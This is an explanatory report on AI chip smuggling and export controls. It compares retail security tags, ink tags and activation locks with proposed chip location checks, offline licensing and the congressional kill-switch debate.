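# Retail security tags and seals as models for tracking AI chips

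## What a custody record must show, and how shops protect goods

Retail security tags are devices that shops fix to goods to make stealing them harder, riskier or less worthwhile. Governments and chipmakers now face a related problem with AI accelerator chips ("AI chips"), the processors built to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200. The United States restricts who may have the most capable of these chips. Enforcing the restriction requires some knowledge of where the chips are after they leave the seller, and therefore a record of custody, meaning physical possession rather than legal ownership or use. Shops have used electronic tags against theft since the 1960s, so their methods are an obvious place to look for ways to track chips.

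### From the factory to the user

An AI chip usually passes through several companies on its way to a user. Nvidia or another American firm designs it, and a factory abroad makes it. A server manufacturer then mounts it, typically with seven others, in an AI server, which is the form in which buyers normally receive their chips. The server may go on to a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a data centre. Jacob Feldgoise, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that this helps smugglers in two ways. American officers have few chances to spot or stop a diverted shipment because the chips are made outside the United States, and each sale along the way gives smugglers another opportunity to divert them.

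Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older practice in which employees watched a production run at the factory, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. An honest escort could answer almost any question about custody. But the practice was expensive and open to abuse, and no company could do it for millions of chips, let alone for the years a chip is in use after delivery.

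Governments have an interest in custody because of export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before sending particular goods to particular countries or buyers. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the system. It brought advanced AI chips under control in October 2022, tightened the rules a year later and has since both loosened and tightened them. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales of the H200 and similar chips to China. In November, BIS issued a rule that, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with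 an exclusion for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. The concern is mainly that chips will be sent on from those countries. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that the licences are an effort to reduce diversion, which is the moving of lawfully sold goods to a place or user that the rules forbid.

A diversion usually starts with a legal sale. As Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country lawfully imports the chips, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. The quantities range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at a time. The disguise can be simple, and Chinese sellers told reporters of shipments labelled as tea or toys, according to *Countering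 AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

According to Feldgoise, BIS draws on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and checks on foreign buyers, and these have led to prosecutions. These sources turn up suspicious cases but do not routinely show where each chip is a year after export. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told AI Frontiers, in *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up. Funding is part of the problem. CNAS compared the agency's yearly enforcement budget of $55 million with the roughly $140 million that smugglers probably cleared in just three reported cases. The Trump administration has since asked for $450 million for the whole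 agency in fiscal 2027, but Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, judges that this would still leave it short of money.

### How many chips have gone astray

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he had probably become aware around 2025 that smugglers might be getting some chips into China. Senators pressed for a number but did not get one, according to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations.

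Outsiders have therefore had to estimate how many chips are smuggled. Tavenner cites over 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The most detailed public attempt, *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, gives a similar median of 466,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 211,000 to 1,086,000. Because chips differ so much in power, it also counts in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines this unit as a chip's peak operations per second at 8-bit precision, divided by the H100's, so a B200 counts as more than two H100s. Epoch AI's median is about 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

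Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips with two models. The first adds up the chips in cases that prosecutors and journalists alleged in 2024 and 2025, about 157,000, reduces that total to allow for allegations that may be false or overstated, and scales up the remainder to account for smuggling that nobody caught. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one handles in a year, with an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer. Every input is a range, so a computer repeatedly draws a value from each range and calculates the total, which produces a spread of possible totals. The first model's median was about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second's about 700,000.

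Most of the uncertainty in the first model comes from one input, the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI allows for a range of 10 to 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent that draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators had found 100,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and a million at 10 per cent. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions.

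Other estimates are similar, but they share so much evidence that they would tend to agree even if that evidence were poor. CNAS estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk then projected its 2025 figure from the CNAS one, and Epoch AI took much of its grey-market model from CNAS. Public allegations alone exceed 150,000 chips, though courts have yet to test most of them, so it seems fair to believe the order of magnitude but put little weight on anything more precise.

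### Five questions about one chip

"Tracking" is a loose word for what an agency in this position needs. Avellar divides the work into verifying location (whether the chips are where they are allowed to be), users (whether the companies that acquire or access them are legitimate) and use (whether the computing power is going to a forbidden purpose). A custody record mostly can't show the purpose of a computation. The "users" category covers two parties who may not know each other, the company that has the chip in its building and the customer who runs programs on it from elsewhere. A report about a chip is also worth little if it concerns the wrong chip, or if someone has interfered with the device that produced it. A full record must therefore show five things: which object it describes, whether anyone has tampered with that object, where it is, who holds it, and who uses it.

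A custody record can answer one question about a server correctly and leave others open. In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the House of Representatives, Allen relayed a report that smugglers who learned of a coming inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and put the copies on other machines. An inspector who checked the numbers against a list would have found nothing missing. Tampering is a separate question, since a genuine server at the right address may no longer contain its original chips.

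A chip's location gets the most attention, but it doesn't establish who is using the chip or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The law already takes more than location into account. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) describes guidance that applies the licence requirement to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, wherever their subsidiaries operate. McGuire writes that Megaspeed's suppliers shipped to it without a licence because on paper it was a Singaporean firm.

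The November 2026 rule also covers use by remote access, in which a customer runs a chip over a network without possessing it. A seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of computing to companies from those countries. Epoch AI's estimates exclude such arrangements because no chip moves.

Whether a method is useful also depends on whom it has to work against and who responds when it gives a warning. A printed serial number is enough to identify a server when warehouse staff are honest, but someone with a label printer can forge it. Inspections can also fail against a dishonest buyer. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some means of detecting diversion of exported chips, and periodic inspection is one of the options the Commerce Department could choose. In *Basic Problems With the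 Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" need not mean unannounced, and that a buyer with enough notice can move the evidence before the auditors arrive.

### Loss and protection in shops

A shop's basic measure of loss is shrinkage, the difference between the stock in its records and the stock it has. Theft, fraud, error, damage and waste all add to shrinkage (Sidebottom, Thornton and colleagues, 2017, *A systematic review of tagging as a method to reduce theft*), so a manager can see from the figure that goods are missing, but not how they were lost or whether a customer or an employee took them.

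Something close to a shrinkage figure exists for one buyer of AI chips, Megaspeed. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, and Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI's model allows for anywhere from none to all of these having gone to China. A shop's stock count has a similar limit, since it shows how many goods are missing but not how many were stolen. Chips are also harder to count than shop goods, because a shop can check its own shelves at any time, whereas a chip seller needs the buyer's cooperation.

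Shops and their suppliers use several devices to reduce shrinkage. An alarm tag, or electronic article surveillance (EAS) tag, sets off an alarm at an exit gate unless a cashier has removed it or switched it off. An ink tag is a clip that stains a garment if a thief forces it off. An RFID tag is a label that sends a number to a reader by radio, and the common retail kind has no battery. A tamper-evident seal is meant to show that someone has opened a package, and need not be strong enough to keep it closed.

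An alarm tag gives only a rough location, by signalling that something unpaid-for is at the door, and the ordinary kind doesn't identify the item. RFID supplies a number for the item, as long as the label stays on the right object. A seal provides evidence only about tampering. An ink tag spoils the goods but answers none of the five questions. None of the four identifies the person carrying the goods.

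Sidebottom and colleagues reviewed fifty studies of tagging and found three explanations for how tags might reduce theft. The most common, in 25 of the studies, is that tags raise the perceived or actual risk of being caught. A visible tag may put a thief off trying, or the alarm may sound and staff may stop the thief. Six studies mention a reduced reward, or benefit denial, which means making stolen goods useless to the thief, usually illustrated by the ink tag. Only two mention greater effort, and the review cites several accounts of how easily shoplifters remove tags. None of the fifty studies measured these mechanisms, so the counts show only what researchers believed. But if staff have heard too many false alarms and wave people through, as the review found in some stores, the actual risk to a thief falls, however well the electronics work.

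Feldgoise reasons similarly about chips. He expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smugglers spend money on evading them, which adds risk and effort, though he calls the size of any deterrent effect unknowable. A chip that stopped working for an unauthorized user would be the counterpart of the ink tag. But far more money is at stake with chips. In one trial in the review, a British chain put alarm tags on everything priced at £5 or more. One smuggler's order for servers containing 2,400 H100s was worth $120 million, or about $50,000 a chip, and a buyer paying that much can afford to hire an engineer to get around the protections.

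The setting differs even more than the price. Until the sale, a shop owns the goods and controls the building. A shoplifter has to defeat the tag quickly, usually within sight of staff, and the tag is needed only until the cashier removes it. An exporter's difficulty begins after the sale, when the buyer keeps the server behind its own locks and has years to study whatever device the seller attached. The buyer may also be the smuggler. According to McGuire, Huang disclaimed responsibility before the senators for where Nvidia's customers resold their chips, and a shop would say the same about goods it had sold. But a shop can put a gate and a guard at its one exit, while a chip in a Malaysian data centre has many ways out, and the officials who want it to stay there work for a government on the other side of the world. If the chip reaches China, the local police have little reason to help,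 because selling it there is legal, as Epoch AI notes.

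## Alarm tags at the shop exit

Alarm tags are probably the most common anti-theft devices in shops. In one global survey of retailers that Sidebottom and colleagues cite, 73 per cent used EAS tags.

### How the alarm works

*Electronic Article Surveillance* (Bamfield, 1994) divides a tag system into three parts: tags on the goods, gates containing radio antennae, and a control unit that runs the antennae and checks whether a signal came from a tag. The manufacturer or shop staff attach the tag. It may be a hard tag, a large piece of plastic held on by a pin, or a soft tag, a thin label that can go inside the packaging. At the till, the cashier removes the hard tag with a special tool, usually a strong magnet, or passes the soft tag over a device that disables it. If a live tag reaches the exit, it responds to the field between the gates and the control unit sounds an alarm, and someone then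 has to stop the customer and find out why.

A radio-frequency tag contains a coil and a capacitor joined in a loop. Energy passes back and forth between them at a natural frequency f = 1/(2π√(LC)), where L is the coil's inductance and C is the capacitor's capacitance. In shops this frequency is usually about 8.2 MHz. Bai and Lu (2026) explain in *Electromagnetic exposure safety assessment of electromagnetic security gates* that the gate sweeps its signal through a range of frequencies. When the sweep reaches the tag's own frequency, the loop absorbs energy and disturbs the field, and the receiver detects the change. The device at the till applies a strong field at that frequency, which breaks down the capacitor's insulation and stops the loop from resonating.

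An acousto-magnetic tag contains a strip of alloy that changes length slightly in a magnetic field and, beside it, a second strip that acts as a weak permanent magnet. The gate sends out short bursts, typically at 58 kHz, which make the alloy strip vibrate. The strip keeps vibrating briefly after each burst, like a struck tuning fork, and gives off a fading magnetic signal. The receiver can detect this faint signal because the transmitter is off between bursts. If the signal's strength and rate of decay fit the expected pattern, the alarm sounds. The cashier's device disables the tag by demagnetizing the second strip, which leaves the alloy strip's response too weak to set off the gate.

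Both kinds of tag carry only one bit of information. Patton and Hardgrave (2008), in *RFID As Electronic Article Surveillance (EAS)*, carried a shopping bag with fifty tagged socks, shirts and pieces of underwear through test gates. An EAS gate could register only an alarm or no alarm on each pass, so it could not count or identify the items. The tag is also no use to staff once it is a few steps outside the door.

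The alarm does not prove that an item is unpaid for, because the tag holds no record of the sale and stays active until the cashier disables it. A customer who has paid will set off the alarm if the cashier forgot to disable the tag, and a thief can leave without setting it off if a friend at the till disabled it.

### What the trials found

Of the fifty studies that Sidebottom and colleagues reviewed, eight measured results, and five of those reported less theft or shrinkage. The tags, goods and measures differed so much that the reviewers did not attempt to pool the results in a meta-analysis. The count of five is generous, because it includes a study of ink tags and the successful half of a trial whose other half went badly. None of the eight studies tested statistically whether the stores with and without tags were alike at the start. The College of Policing's *Retail tagging to prevent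 shop theft*, a summary of the review for police, misleadingly describes the overall effect as not statistically significant, although nobody calculated an overall effect.

Most of the studies measured shrinkage rather than theft itself, but Farrington, Bowen and colleagues tried to measure theft in *An Experiment on the Prevention of Shoplifting*. In 1991 they had trainee managers at a British chain of electrical shops put stickers on small goods such as tapes, films and headphones, and count them at the start and end of each day. Staff moved the sticker to a tally sheet whenever they sold an item, gave it away or used it. If an item disappeared and its sticker was not on the sheet, the researchers treated it as stolen. Two stores received alarm tags, two rearranged their displays, two had a uniformed guard and three changed nothing.

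Over four days before the tags arrived, thieves took 12 of the counted items from one of the tagged stores and 18 from the other. Over the same four days of the following week, with the tags in place, they took 4 and 1 respectively, and six weeks later 2 and 5. The guards had no measurable effect, and the benefit of rearranging the displays had worn off in the one store where the researchers checked again. The numbers are small, and heavy snow kept customers away in the week after the tags went in. But the researchers also compared thefts with sales, to allow for a quiet week, and the share stolen did not fall in the stores that had changed nothing. The tags also seem to have saved each store between £18 and £59 a day on the counted goods alone, against a rough cost of £10.

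The alarm sounded five times in the two stores during that first week, and all five were false alarms. Staff had failed to disable two tags, and a security pass and two pass keys set off the others. Thieves took five items in the same week without setting off the alarm. Since the equipment caught nobody, theft probably fell because people saw the tags or the gates and didn't try to steal. Store staff expected the deterrent effect to wear off, because a thief could shield a tag with a coin or a foil bag, or peel it off in about 30 seconds.

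Bamfield studied the chain that tagged everything priced at £5 or more, under the pseudonym Clothesco. Its shops suffered from violence as well as theft. Over six months, shrinkage in four stores with a new alarm system fell by 28.3 per cent compared with the same months a year earlier, while it rose slightly in a single comparison store. The fall can't all be credited to the tags, because the company chose the four stores by how well their managers argued for the system, and it put a guard at the only exit of each.

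Results also varied from store to store. Shrinkage fell by 40 per cent or more in the two stores with the best managers and by 22 per cent in a third, but it rose in the fourth, where police later arrested four employees for their part in organised theft. In the tagged stores, thieves turned to goods without tags, such as socks, and losses of these rose to 15 per cent of stock. An older alarm system at the same chain had missed many tags and reduced shrinkage by only 7.5 per cent, so a good result with one system is weak evidence of how another will perform.

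The reviewers thought Hayes and Blackwood (2006) had the strongest design. Thirteen American stores had working gates and concealed tags in grooming products, and eight served as controls. The study compared four weeks before the change with ten weeks after it, according to ECR Group (2016), a retail industry group that reviewed much of the same evidence. Hayes and Blackwood found no significant difference in losses, stock on the shelves or sales. Shoppers could not see the tags, so only the gates could have deterred them.

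In a trial by Beck and Palmer, an American clothing retailer replaced visible hard tags with soft ones sewn into the clothes in 355 stores, while 540 other stores kept the hard tags. Shrinkage rose by 251 per cent in the stores that switched and by 33 per cent in the others. The retailer then went back to hard tags, and ECR Group reports that within six months losses had returned to roughly their old level, 14 per cent below those in the control stores. The rise is unlikely to be a coincidence, since losses fell again after the hard tags returned. Its size is less certain, because ECR Group also puts losses in the soft-tag stores at only 53 per cent above those in the control stores, which is hard to reconcile with a 251 per cent increase from a similar starting point.

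Other things besides visibility changed in those stores. Staff said the soft tags were easier to remove, and they found more of them discarded in changing rooms. Staff there also began waving customers through.

A trial on jeans used the same tag in two colours to try to isolate the effect of visibility. With red tags, shrinkage fell by 42 per cent and sales rose by 18 per cent. With beige tags, shrinkage rose by 252 per cent and sales fell by 7 per cent. These results are unreliable because the trial involved only three stores with the new tags and three without, and Sidebottom and colleagues rated it at high risk of all four kinds of bias they looked for. Colour alone also seems unlikely to make so large a difference.

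Later work has not settled the matter. *Testing the Effectiveness of Anti-Theft Wraps Across Product Types in Retail Environments* (Hayes, Strome and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomized trial, run in 56 stores, of a related device made of wires that go around a package. The trial covered cordless drills, weight-loss supplements and skincare products, and the effect on losses varied by product. Sensormatic, which sells hard tags and so has an interest in the result, reports that shrinkage rose at nearly all of its clients that removed them, and more than doubled in one client's test stores within a year. The direction of the change matches Beck and Palmer's result.

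Shops can also consider a system a success even if theft rises. When one British supermarket replaced the bulky locked cases on its CDs with soft tags, shrinkage rose by 134 per cent. But sales rose by 24.7 per cent, against 6.3 per cent in comparison stores, so the supermarket gained overall. An agency that wants to keep chips out of a country has no extra sales to offset the chips it loses.

### Who answers the alarm

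Most alarms are not caused by theft. Sidebottom and colleagues cite false alarm rates of up to 93 per cent, a figure that ECR Group attributes to a 1994 study by Handford. Peacock gives 96 per cent in *The Future of EAS*, based on British research. False alarms occur when cashiers fail to disable tags or customers bring in live tags from other shops, and some untagged objects also set off the gates.

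Staff learn to ignore exit alarms. In Hayes and Blackwood's trial, the alarm went off 3,732 times, and staff approached the customer in only 18 per cent of cases. They identified no thefts, and when they did approach someone, they usually failed to check the goods against the receipt.

Suppose a shop's exit alarm sounds 1,000 times and 93 per cent of the alarms are false, so 70 involve a theft. If staff respond to 18 per cent of alarms regardless of the cause, they will stop 180 people, of whom about 13 are thieves and 167 are not. This is only an illustration, because the two percentages come from different studies and 93 per cent is near the top of the reported range. It also optimistically assumes that staff check properly every time they respond.

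If staff answered all 1,000 alarms, they would catch the 70 thieves but also stop 930 innocent people, some of whom would be angry and might not come back. Ignoring the alarm is a fairly sensible reaction to those odds, so telling staff to try harder would not solve the problem. It makes more sense to reduce the false alarms first. Peacock describes an American home improvement chain that halved them by buying better equipment for disabling tags.

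Peacock also quotes audits of 320 American stores that recorded failures at each stage. Only 60 per cent of the gates could read a soft tag inside a product. In 91 per cent of the stores nobody acknowledged the alarm, and when somebody did, only 5 per cent of the responses involved anything useful, such as looking at the receipt. Multiplying the three shares (0.60 × 0.09 × 0.05) gives 0.0027, so a thief could expect a useful response to fewer than three in every 1,000 thefts.

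False alarms do less harm where it is someone's job to respond to them. Each Clothesco store had about four a day, and Bamfield thought they kept the guard alert and reminded customers that the system worked.

### Could a port be the gate?

Alarm tags would work for AI chips only if every chip had to pass through a gate where someone acts on the alarm. Borders look promising because goods already stop there for paperwork and customs officers have powers that shop guards lack.

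But gates at American ports would miss the many chips that never pass through them. The gates would have to stand at ports, airports and road crossings in every country from which a smuggler might send chips to China. Smugglers would be drawn to any crossing without gates, just as shoplifters prefer a door without sensors. When one of the electrical shops in the 1991 experiment installed tags, the manager of a nearby shop thought that thefts from his own shop had gone up. A passenger could also carry a handful of chips in a bag.

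The tag would also have to survive in the hands of a buyer who can take the server apart in private. Servers contain a lot of metal, and Farrington and colleagues found their tags unsuitable for goods with a high metal content. A metal crate might block the signal much as a shoplifter's foil bag does.

Even if engineers solved all these problems, somebody would still have to decide when to switch the tag off. Shops do it at the sale, which would be too early for chips. If the exporter disabled the tag on delivery to Malaysia, no alarm would sound when the buyer sent the server on to China. If the tag stayed on, it would set off the alarm at every border, including on journeys that the licence allows. If 20 out of 1,000 tagged consignments were going to a forbidden buyer, all 1,000 would trigger the alarm and 98 per cent of the alarms would be false, which is worse than the worst figure from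 the shops. To pick out the 20, an officer would need to know which server was in the crate, who was sending it and where it was allowed to go. A one-bit tag can't supply any of that, and the customs form is unreliable because the smuggler fills it in.

The officer would also need a reason to act. Customs staff in a third country follow their own country's laws and priorities, so an American agency could only ask for help and wait. Shops have a milder version of this problem. One British retailer told Sidebottom and colleagues that police often took more than an hour to arrive after staff had detained a suspect, so the company detained people only in extreme circumstances.

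Smugglers are also harder to deter with tags than opportunistic shoplifters are. ECR Group concludes that tags deter opportunists much more than professionals, and cites interviews in which 55 per cent of professional thieves said that tags never deterred them. It also cites a survey in which only 2 per cent of 1,358 caught shoplifters said that tags would deter them, but that figure is weaker evidence than it seems because the survey excluded anyone whom tags had already deterred. A small reseller tempted by a quick profit might hesitate at a visible tag, but a network that sets up shell companies to move thousands of chips has already planned for bigger obstacles.

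The door of the data centre is a better match for the shop exit than any port. A building has few doors, and servers rarely leave except for repair or replacement, so an alarm there would be unusual enough to justify a phone call. But the buyer owns the door and employs the guard. Clothesco's fourth store had the same gates as the other three, but it also had dishonest staff, whom the alarm did not expose. Head office exposed them by asking why losses were rising at that store when they had fallen at the other three, which it could do because it had stock figures for all four.

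## Ink tags, dye packs and goods that stop working when stolen

An ink tag works without anyone having to respond to it, unlike an exit alarm, because it ruins the stolen item. Its plastic clip holds glass vials of indelible ink, which break if anyone forces the tag off without the cashier's special tool. DiLonardo and Clarke (1996), in *Reducing the rewards of shoplifting*, illustrate this approach, called benefit denial, with hotel wardrobe hangers that have no hook and so are useless at home.

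### Ink on clothes and banknotes

An ink tag works as well at the thief's home as in the shop, so the shop doesn't need a gate or a guard. But the tag saves the shop money only if thieves know about it in advance. If someone steals a dress and ruins it removing the tag at home, the shop has still lost the dress. Manufacturers therefore print a warning on the tag.

Banks have long used the same principle against robbers. A dye pack looks like a bundle of banknotes, and the cashier hands it over with the real ones. In the common design, a radio transmitter at the door starts a timer in the pack as the robber leaves. Some seconds later the pack bursts and stains the money. The pack relies on equipment at the exit, but nobody has to chase or confront the robber.

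A Swedish company brought ink tags to European shops in the 1980s. They were bulky and awkward to use, shoplifters soon learned to defeat them, and the tags failed in Europe. Smaller tags, little more than an inch across, did better in the United States from 1990. Between 1991 and 1995, manufacturers sold well over 50 million ink tags and similar devices, such as a clamp that damages a pair of glasses if a thief pulls it off.

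DiLonardo and Clarke published the first test of whether ink tags worked, based on two small studies at a chain of more than 1,000 women's clothing stores. The chain had put $11,000 alarm systems in about half of its stores, where sales and losses were high enough to justify the cost. An ink tag system cost $7,800 and avoided some nuisances, such as alarms set off by tagged clothes hanging too near the door.

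The first study covered 14 new stores that opened with ink tags in 1990 and 1991. Their shrinkage averaged 1.49 per cent of sales, about 14 per cent lower than the chain-wide average of 1.74 per cent. The ink tags may explain little of this difference, because new stores may lose less anyway, and the researchers could not check how closely these stores resembled the rest of the chain. Results also varied widely, from annual shrinkage of $34,400 at one store to slightly more stock than the books showed at another.

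In the second study, four stores that had high losses despite their alarm tags switched to ink tags. Over the next year their combined shortage fell about 42 per cent, from $191,500 to $111,600, and from 4.5 to 2.4 per cent of sales. Every store improved, by between 14 and 55 per cent. The authors found this more convincing than the first study because it compared the same stores before and after.

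They also acknowledged that four stores are a small sample to generalize from, and that novelty might explain some of the effect. The study had no comparison stores, and losses that are unusually high in one year tend to fall somewhat the next, whatever anyone does. Management also started counting the tags every week, which may have made staff more careful.

After using the tags for five years, the chain found signs that they had become slightly less effective, possibly because shoplifters had got better at defeating them. One way to defeat a tag is to obtain a removal tool, and suppliers constantly reminded shops to keep their tools secure.

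Later publications have made the result look stronger than it was. In their table of studies, Sidebottom and colleagues attribute the 42 per cent fall to the 14 new stores, although it occurred in the four that switched. The mistake matters because they found no other evaluation of ink tags. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of Shoplifting*, a guide for police, describes the work as the one rigorous evaluation of ink tags. That overstates the rigour of a before-and-after comparison of four stores.

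### Radios, phones and power tools

A lock can deny thieves the benefit of stolen electronics without damaging them. Carmakers, for example, began fitting radios that need a secret code to work after being removed from the car. DiLonardo and Clarke cite Braga and Clarke's *Improved Radios and More Stripped Cars in Germany* (1994) for evidence that thieves were less likely to target car models with coded radios. That need not mean less theft overall, because a thief who recognizes a coded radio can break into another car instead.

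Phones show the same shift between targets. In 2013 Apple introduced Activation Lock, which prevents anyone without the owner's password from setting up a stolen iPhone, even after erasing it. The following year, New York's attorney general reported that thefts of Apple devices in the city had fallen while thefts of Samsung phones, most of which then lacked such a lock, had risen. Police counts like these can't rule out other causes, but a general fall in street crime would not explain why Samsung thefts rose.

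Stolen iPhones kept some value despite the lock. Dealers can break up a locked phone and sell its screen and cameras, and some thieves send the owner messages posing as Apple to get the password. Apple extended the lock to some parts in 2024. If an AI server's AI chips stopped working, its other parts, such as ordinary processors, memory and power supplies, would also keep some value, but they would sell for far less than the working machine.

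Lowe's, an American home improvement chain, has presented a proof of concept called Project Unlock, in which a power tool would leave the factory unable to run and the till would activate it when the customer paid. The proof of concept does not show whether this would reduce theft.

Activation at the till suits shops because thieves haven't paid. It would do little against diversion, because a front company pays in full and would receive working chips. A lock meant to prevent diversion has to keep requiring permission after the sale.

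### A chip that needs a licence

Researchers call the chip version offline licensing. CNAS and RAND, another American think tank, each published a proposal for it in January 2024. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) then described how a manufacturer might add it to existing chips by changing their firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip.

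A licence in this design is a small file that lets one named chip run for a set number of clock cycles, the basic time steps of a processor. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last a little under a week at about 1.8 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100. The regulator signs the file with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key stored in its firmware.

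The chip accepts a licence only if it names that chip and has a higher serial number than any the chip has used before. This stops an owner from using one licence on many chips or reusing it on the same one, provided that nobody can fake a chip's identity. The chip then records the serial number and counts down its allowance as it works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives another licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder version in which a chip with an expired licence may run at reduced capacity.

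The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because its owner can request licences by email and carry the files to it on a storage device. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place. The chip therefore has to stop by default, like a train that brakes when the driver lets go of the handle.

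A single faulty release can undo the firmware version of this approach. A chip accepts any firmware its manufacturer has signed, unless a counter inside the chip rules out that release as too old. Owners can therefore exploit a flawed release indefinitely if they never move the counter past it. Nvidia made a similar mistake after limiting the cryptocurrency mining speed of some of its graphics cards in 2021. It accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model.

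Firmware also has no effect on chips whose owners refuse to install it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier access to future purchases. That would work for a cloud company that buys openly, but a Chinese firm with smuggled chips has little reason to install software that would shut them down.

Petrie's later design puts the lock in the circuits of new chips. Thousands of small security blocks would each control a minor but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. Each block would generate a random number and send it to the licensing authority through the owner. The authority would return a licence valid only for that number, so old licences could not be reused. Because even a small fault can spoil a whole computation, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

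A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of the chip. Petrie designed the system mainly to resist a secret project with about a billion dollars and the expertise to unlock more than 10,000 chips. A government with physical access to the chips would be harder to resist, and smuggling chips into China could give the Chinese government that access. Chips with this design would also take years to reach the market, and longer to replace those already in use.

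Even a perfect lock would work only if the authority knew when to refuse a licence. A front company in Malaysia could send its chips to China, keep requesting licences as if the chips were still in Malaysia, and forward the files to the new holder. Petrie acknowledges that smugglers would have to make false applications, and suggests that a regulator could stop licensing any chips that an inspector found missing. Licensing gives the regulator a way to act on a failed inspection or location check, but it doesn't show where a chip is or who holds it. It also doesn't stop a customer in China from renting time on a licensed chip in Malaysia.

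### What Congress has proposed

The main bill in Congress could originally have led to compulsory disabling of chips, but it has since moved away from that. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, required a means of verifying the location of exported chips. It also required the Commerce Department to study further measures, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The department would have had to require any of these measures it judged appropriate within two years of completing the study.

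By July 2025, a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) contained a clause about kill switches. Representative Bill Huizenga kept the clause in a version offered as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) specifies that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing limits where a chip will work.

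This clause is weaker than a ban, because it only stops people from reading the text as an order to require kill switches. The amendment also calls for a study of "enhanced" mechanisms and allows the Secretary to require them afterwards. These can include any method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use. A future Secretary might argue that licensing qualifies. Opponents would reply that the clause shows what Congress intended, and their argument would probably be stronger. Rehman calculates that under the version a House committee passed in March 2026, enhanced mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment.

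That committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In November it was one of three chip measures Congress might include in the defence bill, as Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported.

The same month, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had privately agreed that the company could implement the bill's tracking measures. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The conversation was about tracking, so we can't infer from it whether Nvidia thinks a licensing lock would work.

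Some supporters would rather reward chipmakers than compel them. CNAS (2024) proposed that the Commerce Department define a set of security features and exempt hardware that has them from new export restrictions. A proposal on rebuilding.tech lists offline licensing as a possible condition of export, but warns that some mechanisms may need years of research before they are secure.

### The dispute over kill switches

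Nvidia rejects any built-in way to disable chips. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, argues that such a switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Anyone who learned to use the switch could turn it against lawful owners, and Nvidia's processors run medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI models. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposes the Chip Security Act, also warns that people could die if an attacker shut down chips in a hospital or power system without backup.

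Both cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted calls and messages but gave the government a way to decrypt them. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the government's access mechanism, and only one commercial phone used the chip.

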